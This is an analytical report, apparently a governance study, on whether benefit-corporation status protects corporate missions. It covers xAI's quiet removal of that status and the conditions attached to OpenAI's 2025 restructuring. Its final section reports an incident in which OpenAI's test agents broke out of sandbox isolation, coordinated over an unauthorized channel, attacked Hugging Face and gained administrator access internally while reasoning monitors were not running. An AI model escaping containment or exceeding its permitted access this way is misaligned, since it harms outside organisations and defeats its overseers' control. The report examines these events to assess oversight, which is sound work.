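Still, the contract did more for the mission than legal form did in any of the other cases. For two decades it allowed a subsidiary to take political positions that few multinationals would have chosen, and it gave the directors at least some claims that a court will hear. Some investors also supported the mission. A group of Magnum shareholders asked how the company would preserve the board's independence and argued that the conflict could damage the brand, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

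### The pattern and its exceptions

In most of these cases the mission depended on what the people with the votes wanted. Shareholders followed their boards, casting about 99% of votes for adopting benefit status at Veeva and more than 99% for dropping it at Allbirds. When an investor with few votes succeeded, as at Etsy, it did so because it could plausibly win over the others.

Missions were most vulnerable when a company ran short of cash or came under new leadership. The student lender MPower, whose directors won the first Delaware ruling on PBC duties, was one of the companies in Dorff and colleagues' sample. When it needed money in 2025, two lenders were able to demand terms that could give them control. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that one of them had already chosen two of MPower's nine directors. The lenders gained the power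 to change the company's mission, though they may not have used it.

Ben & Jerry's is the main exception, because its independent directors had real influence for years without owning the company. Their powers came from a detailed agreement that Unilever had reasons to honour while the brand's activism helped sales. The agreement's weak point was enforcement. A founder copying it would need to specify who may sue and prevent the parent from changing the rules for board membership on its own.

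A handful of well-known cases cannot show how often missions erode, because journalists write about companies that abandon a cause or fight over one, while companies that quietly keep their promises get little coverage. It is also impossible to know what would have happened at Allbirds or Etsy under a different legal form. Dammann made a more systematic comparison, matching each of 19 PBCs with 20 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for as long. He found no statistically significant difference in their environmental, social and governance ratings, but these ratings are crude, and 19 companies are too few to detect a modest effect. A better test would follow both groups for a decade and record what they did whenever the mission conflicted with profit.

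### What is different about AI developers

AI developers depend on outside capital even more than these companies did. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised more than $85 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Much of that money is for rockets and satellites, but the total is over thirty times what all 295 PBCs in the venture capital study raised in seven years. The largest single round in that sample was $300 million.

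Elon Musk has about 42% of the economic interest in SpaceX and more than 80% of the votes, so a hedge fund with 2% of the stock could not do to SpaceX what one did to Etsy. A founder with that much control who cared about safety could ignore a good deal of investor pressure. If he stopped caring, the other shareholders could do very little about it.

PBCs in the venture capital study raised smaller rounds than their peers, but investors have put enormous sums into Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes some of the older evidence less useful. These investments fit the argument that investors will overlook an unusual legal form when a company's prospects are good enough. Investors have been less willing to accept arrangements that might limit their returns, and some of OpenAI's investors made part of their money conditional on a change in its structure.

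Carbon offsets and donated staff time cost a consumer brand little, but an AI developer that holds back a new model for safety reasons could lose billions of dollars in sales and fall behind its rivals. No company in these cases gave up nearly that much for its mission, so the cases offer almost no evidence about whether investors would accept such a loss.

A buyout like the one at Ben & Jerry's is less likely, because few buyers could afford a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, as Anthropic was before its listing. Pressure is more likely to come from the terms of the next funding round or, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, from stock market investors who want faster growth.

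## xAI's adoption and removal of benefit status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in Nevada in March 2023. It became a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 9 May 2024, and the public found out about the change more than a year later.

Accounts differ on when xAI became a benefit corporation. In the most detailed chronology, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, says xAI registered as a standard for-profit company in March 2023 and amended its charter in April to add a benefit purpose. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes xAI as a benefit corporation from incorporation. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* cites a Nevada filing from late November 2023, which may only have repeated a purpose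 already in the charter.

Whichever date is right, the first press report came at the end of December 2023, from the news site The Information. By the Future of Life Institute's dates, xAI was a benefit corporation for about thirteen months, and the public knew for the last four or five.

xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*. Nevada's statute uses almost the same words to define the general public benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. Anthropic's purpose clause is vague but mentions AI, while xAI's could have applied to a company in any industry.

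### What Nevada required

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the communities around the company's facilities, and the local and global environment. They do not have to put any of these first unless the company has said it will prioritize a specific public benefit.

Nevada's reporting rules follow the stricter model that most states use. Each year the company must publish a report in which it measures itself against a standard written by an outside body. It may leave proprietary and financial information out of the version it posts online. The board must say whether it thinks the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose, and if so, how. The statute requires only that an outsider write the standard, although The Decoder reported that an outsider has to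 make the assessment.

The annual report is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year. If xAI's financial year followed the calendar, its first report was due on 29 April 2024, and it had dropped its benefit status by about 9 May. There is no sign that it published a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, summarizing a CNBC investigation, says the company failed to deliver annual reports, though probably only one fell due. More than nine in ten of the benefit corporations in Murray's 2014 study had no report either. But many of those were tiny, while in late 2023 xAI was already planning to raise at least $1 billion, so it could have afforded to write one.

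Giving up benefit status is also harder in Nevada than in Delaware, where a simple majority of the stock is normally enough. Nevada requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that ordinarily have no vote, and a company's articles cannot lower that threshold. Anyone with more than a third of a single class could therefore have blocked the change, even if Musk had most of the votes overall. Others did have a stake in xAI, since The Information had reported that investors in X, Musk's social network, would own 25% of it.

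If xAI followed the law, either its other investors agreed to drop the status or they held too little of any class to stop it. The statute did not require the company to tell anyone else.

Before xAI removed its benefit status, the company, any director, or a shareholder with at least 2% of a class could have sued over the missing report or neglect of its benefit purpose. As in California, they could not have won damages for xAI's failure to create a public benefit. Grok's users and people living near xAI's buildings could not normally sue over either failure. Once a valid vote had ended the status, a shareholder who disliked the result had few grounds to sue.

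### How the removal came to light

Well-informed people continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation for fifteen months after it dropped that status. Farrell Fritz's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a law firm's note on a $5 billion funding round that valued xAI at $50 billion, asked whether investors had overlooked the risks of a legal form that xAI had already given up. Fortune (2025) called xAI a public benefit corporation in May, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed it as one in the July edition of its safety index.

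xAI's own lawyers made the same claim in court. From November 2024 the company took part in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and its filings there called it a Nevada benefit corporation. In May 2025, a year after the removal, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff again described it as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk".

On 25 August 2025 CNBC and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a watchdog group, made the change public. CNBC relied on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. According to CNBC, even Musk's attorney appeared not to know about the change. If so, benefit status mattered so little to running the company that one of its lawyers could miss its removal for a year. He may instead have known and said it anyway, which would be worse, but there is no evidence of that.

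### xAI's conduct before and after

If benefit status had restrained xAI, its conduct should have become worse after May 2024. In some respects it did.

A month after dropping its benefit status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, according to MediaPost. The company and its supplier had promised pollution controls but had not installed them by August 2025. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over 27 turbines at a second data center, Colossus 2, alleging that xAI lacked the necessary permits. By June there were 57 turbines, according to Bode and Masnick of the blog Techdirt, who are severe critics of Musk. That month the US Justice Department sided with xAI and argued that cutting off the power would threaten national security.

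The turbines are the closest thing to a test of the legal duty, because directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider nearby communities and the local environment. But they only have to consider them, so a board could have complied by discussing asthma rates in Memphis and recording the discussion in its minutes before switching the turbines on. xAI had probably started planning the data center while the duty still applied.

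Anthropic, which has benefit status, agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at the same site, the two Colossus data centers, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The turbines' neighbors arguably qualify, but any weight the directors gave them did not prevent the deal.

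Grok's most serious known failure also came after xAI removed its benefit status. Over the 2025–26 holidays, users had Grok generate sexual images of real people without their consent. *Grok Creator SpaceXAI Sues Minnesota AG to Stop Ban on Nudification* (Pearl, 2026) reports an extrapolated estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children. In July 2026 the company sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, though it accepted that the state had an interest in stopping people from spreading the images.

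xAI is also challenging a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. LASST, which had helped expose the change of status, filed a brief supporting the law along with 28 scholars and civil society groups (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

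xAI's published safety work, on the other hand, improved. As a benefit corporation it had no public safety framework and published no results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Within two weeks of the removal it signed the voluntary safety commitments that governments had arranged for a summit in Seoul. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. Its record was still patchy: it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and added one about six weeks later.

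None of this shows much about the effect of the legal form, because the comparison covers only one company, which Musk controlled throughout, and its product changed a great deal. Grok reached X's users only in November 2023, so the benefit period covers about six months of public use. Grok could not generate images until after xAI dropped benefit status. A text chatbot with few users had fewer ways to cause harm, regardless of its maker's charter.

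The improvements also have other likely causes, since rival developers had begun publishing safety frameworks and governments were starting to demand them. SpaceX's prospectus lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that may impose safety and reporting requirements on developers like xAI. The benefit period is slightly more informative on its own, since xAI had no visible safety practice during thirteen months with the status. But xAI was then a new company, and new companies often have little to show.

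### The mergers with X and SpaceX

Musk then combined xAI with his other businesses. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's prospectus treats both as deals between companies under common control.

The deal, paid in SpaceX shares, valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies. The holding company became a limited liability company, and in July the business took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

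If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, any merger that ended the status would have needed the same two-thirds vote in every class. SpaceX could instead have kept xAI as a subsidiary with its status intact. But SpaceX would have been the only shareholder, much as Unilever was at Ben & Jerry's, and could have removed the status at any time. Nevada lets people who own 5% of a parent company sue on behalf of a benefit corporation it owns, but a 5% stake in SpaceX would have cost about $88 billion at its offering price of $135 a share.

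SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so its directors have no balancing duty for shareholders to enforce. Its bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Those who sue must prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Musk also dominates the class of shares that elects a majority of the board.

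### Musk's explanation

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have explained publicly why the company gave up the status. Musk came closest in April 2026, when he testified in his case against OpenAI. Asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, he said it "creates some safety risk", and he agreed that xAI had that risk (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). But he said OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

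Musk answered the inconsistency by saying that he objects to turning a charity into a business but sees nothing wrong with starting out as a business (The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026)). When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to build advanced AI, Musk replied that he had formed OpenAI and asked why he would create another, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

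This is a coherent defense of running xAI for profit, but a benefit corporation is a for-profit company too. Musk could have kept the status, raised money and stayed in control. Investors may have asked him to drop it, since xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, and the Allbirds board gave fundraising as a reason for the same step. The timing is the only evidence that they asked. Equally, someone at xAI may have noticed that a report was overdue and decided the status wasn't worth the paperwork.

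### Why nobody stopped it

The removal went unnoticed partly because xAI was private. Allbirds, a listed company, had to explain its decision to shareholders and publish the vote count. The only public trace of xAI's decision was an amended document in a state register. Publicity would not have prevented the removal, though, because insiders at xAI had the votes they needed, as they did at Allbirds.

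Nevada's law was about as protective as benefit corporation statutes get. It required a vote in every class of shares and set a threshold that the company could not lower, but it gave no say to anyone without shares. A controlling owner of a private company can therefore remove the status at will, without the public noticing.

That conclusion does not apply to a company where someone else has a veto, as two attorneys general effectively had over OpenAI's restructuring. Nevada also lets a company require an even larger vote to give up benefit status, but a founder in Musk's position decides whether to include that requirement and has an obvious reason to leave it out if he might later want to drop the status.

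## The conditions attached to OpenAI's 2025 conversion

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the business.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money, limiting investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. The board used that control in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

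### What investors wanted

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would reportedly have held a stake worth about $30 billion, with no more say than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain.

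Investors had made a great deal of funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion if it had not converted. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment as the conversion went through in October 2025. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance.

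OpenAI had an obvious reason to make that argument to a regulator, and Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed it, arguing that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. Obsolete agrees that a cap so high matters only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, but infers that investors who wanted it removed must have thought this possible. The SoftBank money suggests that at least one very large investor did care about the cap. None of these investors was objecting to benefit status, and a PBC was less restrictive for them because it has no cap on returns and no charity with the final say.

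Opponents wanted the attorneys general to block the plan. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is not the same as building it. A plan that helped OpenAI raise money to build AGI could therefore still harm that purpose.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter that month, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gives them one, whereas the agreement governing the existing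 company put the mission first.

Negotiations continued until late October. Microsoft, an early investor that could also have blocked the conversion, agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

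Investors got the caps removed entirely but got only part of what the first plan offered on control.

### Two agreements

The conditions are in two documents with nearly identical terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The memorandum is a contract that neither side can end alone, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute over it.

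The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The PBC is not a party, although many of the terms concern what it will do. If the PBC failed to publish a required report, Bonta's clearest claim would probably be against the nonprofit for allowing the failure.

Very little in the agreements comes from the law on benefit corporations:

| Condition | Does the PBC statute require it? | Who can enforce it |
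|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No, the statute requires balancing | Attorneys general; probably stockholders too, because it is in the charter |
| The Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them | No | The Foundation, as holder of the special shares; attorneys general |
| The SSC can stop a model's release | No | The Foundation, under a contract with the PBC; attorneys general |
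| 21 days' notice of major changes | No | Attorneys general |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | No | Attorneys general |
| Annual public report | In part: a statement every two years, to stockholders only | Attorneys general; stockholders for the statutory part |
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | No | Attorneys general |

Members of the public, including OpenAI's users, cannot enforce any of these conditions. They can only ask an attorney general to act.

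### Decisions about safety

The PBC's charter must require its directors, on "safety and security issues", to consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware law allows this because section 141(a) of its corporation statute lets a charter alter the board's usual authority over the business.

The balancing duty requires directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, which the mission-only clause forbids in safety decisions. If worrying test results led OpenAI's board to consider delaying a model, at a cost of $5 billion in sales, the balancing duty alone would let the directors record in the minutes that the $5 billion outweighed the risk, and a court would probably accept that. Under the mission-only clause, the same minutes would be evidence that the directors had broken the charter.

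The clause might also remove two obstacles to a stockholder lawsuit. The 2% ownership threshold applies to lawsuits over the balancing duty, and courts apply the lenient sound-judgment test to decisions that involve balancing. Directors who may consider only one thing are not balancing, so arguably neither rule applies, though no court has ruled on this. Stockholders would still have little reason to sue, so the attorneys general are more likely to enforce the clause.

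Directors could still release the model if they sincerely believed that doing so served the mission, and the business judgment rule would protect them. The agreements require the PBC to follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, and those principles include technical leadership as well as long-term safety. A director could argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful company took the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research. Directors could therefore consider revenue, but they would have to justify it as a means to the mission.

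The wording of the mission is also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine filings, and that the latest version dropped every reference to safety. The change should not affect the directors' duty, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI, which would help a court interpret the mission as covering safety.

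A more serious problem is that the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", beyond specifying that they include everything the SSC decides. The clause applies only after someone classifies a question as a safety issue, and the directors are the first to do so.

The clause clearly covers a decision to delay a model because of its test results. It is less clear whether the clause covers how fast to train the next model, how much computing power to give safety researchers, or whether to sell to the military. If the directors treat these as business questions, they can return to balancing the mission against other interests, and a court would probably review their decisions leniently. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported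 in its September update that OpenAI had still not published its interpretation of the phrase.

### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with exceptions for one existing class, create other shares that vote on directors.

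Any Delaware company could create shares like these. They prevent what happened at Allbirds and xAI, where shareholders with enough votes deleted the public purpose. At OpenAI, even holders of a large majority of the stock cannot do so without the Foundation's agreement.

Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that they could use this power against a director who seemed too devoted to the mission. But if the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, so the removal would fail if Microsoft also voted against it. If a removal did succeed, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

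The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. At the time of the conversion, eight of the Foundation's nine directors were also directors of the PBC, so those eight held almost all of the power to replace the PBC's directors. The ninth was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission, and that the attorneys general can enforce it. That helps, but a director who sits on both boards has to remember which duty applies in each meeting. The agreements require annual training on this. They also require at least one current director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the conversion. On a board of nine, that could still leave seven people on both boards.

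The memorandum also requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Altman does not qualify because he is an employee. Watchdog groups have identified three other directors who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial success. On the groups' stricter reading, only four of the eight directors were independent, one short of a majority.

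The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, but only if its directors believe that this serves the mission. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, which requires notice to the attorneys general.

### Stopping a release

Kolter chairs the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC can require OpenAI to add safeguards and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power depends partly on a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security.

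In an ordinary PBC, stockholders who think a product is dangerous can only sue the board or try to replace its members. The SSC can act before the product comes out. Its power is also easier to enforce than the directors' duty to balance interests, because an attorney general could readily show that OpenAI had released a model against the committee's decision.

A committee that always approved would be much harder for the attorneys general to deal with. They could argue that its members had neglected their duty to the mission, but they would need to know what the members had seen and why they had agreed. Not For Private Gain recommends that the attorneys general insist on written reasons for each important decision when it is made.

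The limits of the SSC's authority are also hard to establish from outside. They depend on the contract with the PBC and on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not made public. The memorandum covers model development as well as deployment, but it expressly lets the committee halt only releases. It does not settle whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test, which matters because a model can do harm before release.

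The members of the SSC are part-time directors who oversee thousands of employees. The agreements partly address this by requiring the PBC to give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could be one of the most useful terms in the memorandum, but only if the Foundation asks for help.

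The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays. The coalition points to the warrant, which rewards speed because it pays out only if the shares rise tenfold in 15 years. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive, since their value also depends on OpenAI's commercial success. The mission-only clause forbids the committee's members to consider these financial incentives when they review a model.

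### What the attorneys general can see and do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware's attorney general gets the same notice for all but a headquarters move. The notice to California does not count until it includes all the material facts, and California's attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

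An attorney general who objects to a proposed change cannot veto it and would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or ask a court to stop it. The Grunin Center notes that the attorneys general can act on a notice only as existing state law allows, so the agreements mainly give them time and information rather than new power.

Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet the California office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The office must receive timely information about OpenAI's operations and its progress toward the mission. These meetings could reveal problems long before a lawsuit would, but the public can't know what is discussed.

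The PBC must publish an annual report on progress toward its mission. Delaware law requires less frequent reports and does not require them to be public. But the Grunin Center points out that the agreements do not specify what the company must measure, how it should choose the measures, or any outside benchmark, so a company could probably comply by publishing promotional material.

An attorney general can also sue without relying on the agreements. California sued the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026, after experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would apply to an AI developer of any legal form.

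### Judging the outcome

Jennings had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review the deal. She announced that its terms would ensure the primacy of the nonprofit's safety mission "throughout the OpenAI enterprise". California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would be prioritized.

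Jennings's claim is broader than the terms support. The mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security. In all other decisions, OpenAI's directors balance it against stockholders' interests, as the directors of any other PBC do.

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit controlled the company's management. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so it might never have been sold. The nonprofit lost all of this, along with its claim to profits above the caps.

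Removing the profit caps could cost the nonprofit a great deal of money, but only if OpenAI is extremely successful. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit, which now has about a quarter of the shares plus whatever the warrant brings.

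The coalition's comparison with the old structure is fairer than one with the abandoned first plan, because the attorneys general could have asked a court to block the conversion and leave the old structure in place. But the board struggled to use its broad control under that structure, as Altman's quick return after it fired him showed. The new agreements replace that control with narrower powers that at least two outside officials can enforce.

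### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Elon Musk came closest of any private party to undoing the conversion. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it before trial. She later dismissed his breach of contract claim but let his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment proceed. By April 2026 Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the suit as worth $150 billion.

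A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to the people who funded it as a charity. The dismissal leaves the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its mission.

### After a stock market listing

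On the day OpenAI completed the conversion, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" because the company needed capital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year and mentioned the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

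OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

Nothing in the memorandum ends the Class N shares or the SSC's powers when the company lists. A listing requires notice to the attorneys general only if it involves one of the four changes on the list. But OpenAI had not publicly confirmed by September 2026 that these arrangements would continue, as Not For Private Gain asked it to. New investors may press for weaker terms, as earlier ones did. The Foundation's board would have to approve any cut in the Foundation's rights, and most of its members are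 also directors of the company that would be raising the money.

A listing would make some enforcement easier. As at Anthropic, the stake a stockholder needs to sue over the balancing duty would fall to $2 million, from about $25 billion at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking. American securities rules also require a company to file its charter and material contracts with its prospectus, so the SSC's contract with the PBC might become public. But each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage and makes it slightly easier for other stockholders to remove a director.

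Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, wants Bonta to act before the listing. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, it asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review whether the Foundation's governance protects them from conflicts of interest. Bonta cannot rewrite the memorandum on his own. His best ground for reopening it would be evidence that OpenAI gave his office false or incomplete information, because his agreement not to object depended on what the company told him.

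## OpenAI's first year under those conditions

The agreements with the two attorneys general had been in force for nearly nine months when OpenAI's experimental models broke into another company's computers. Before that, the best evidence of how the conditions worked in practice came from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Two delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

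Kolter's court testimony is evidence in the committee's favor. He gave it in a case where the other side was trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. None of the ordinary benefit corporations in the earlier cases had a body outside management that held back a product for the sake of the mission.

But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee's authority rests partly on a board resolution from September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreements. The number of releases it reviewed is also unknown, so two delays could mean the committee is strict or lenient. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

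### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI later said that its AI agents began using an unauthorized message board the same day, 12 May. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing these on cybersecurity work, and each was supposed to run alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In July around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems.

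The conditions govern people's decisions, so it matters what OpenAI's staff decided at each step and whether anyone had to tell the board or the SSC. Not For Private Gain compiled the dates from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press coverage.

In May, a team noticed that agents in separate sandboxes were messaging each other but did not recognize this as a warning. None of the published conditions obliges staff to report such a discovery to the SSC. Kolter is entitled to any safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but this helps him only if someone has told the directors. It is not public whether anyone did.

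On 27 June, OpenAI let the evaluation continue after its responders traced suspicious activity to it and advised that stopping it "was not required". The mission-only clause, which bars directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety decisions, ought to matter most in a case like this, but it binds directors, and the advice apparently came from employees. A rule referring every suspected escape to the SSC would have covered this case, but OpenAI has not published one.

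On 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. It had patched the server and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board the agents had used to communicate. They found another way to communicate within days. Restarting a test that has just gone wrong is a safety decision, but it is not a release, and the SSC's express power to halt covers only releases. The committee's broader approval right might cover a restart, but that depends on its unpublished contract with the PBC.

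OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had earlier stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee's job includes reviewing safety processes during model development, so it could have asked which tests the monitors covered. There is no public record of whether it did.

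OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Neither the board nor the SSC could have intervened during the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and later said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

Some of these warnings must look clearer in hindsight. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems after being accidentally left outside a sandbox, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI or its legal form. But one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which makes it harder to treat the attack as a surprise.

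Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause because of the incident. The evidence supports little more than that. The clause restricts the reasons directors may act on, and a careless decision by staff does not prove that any director put revenue first. Proving that would require minutes or messages in which directors weighed the cost or the schedule.

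The more obvious weakness is that the conditions bind directors and a committee, while employees make most safety decisions and may never refer them to either. Directors' ordinary duty of oversight partly covers this gap, but a stockholder suing over a breach of that duty would have to show something close to bad faith.

### A safety framework older than the agreements

During the incident, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was a version from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found it unchanged after 17 months, though OpenAI may have reviewed it without making changes. The text still described the old corporate structure and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

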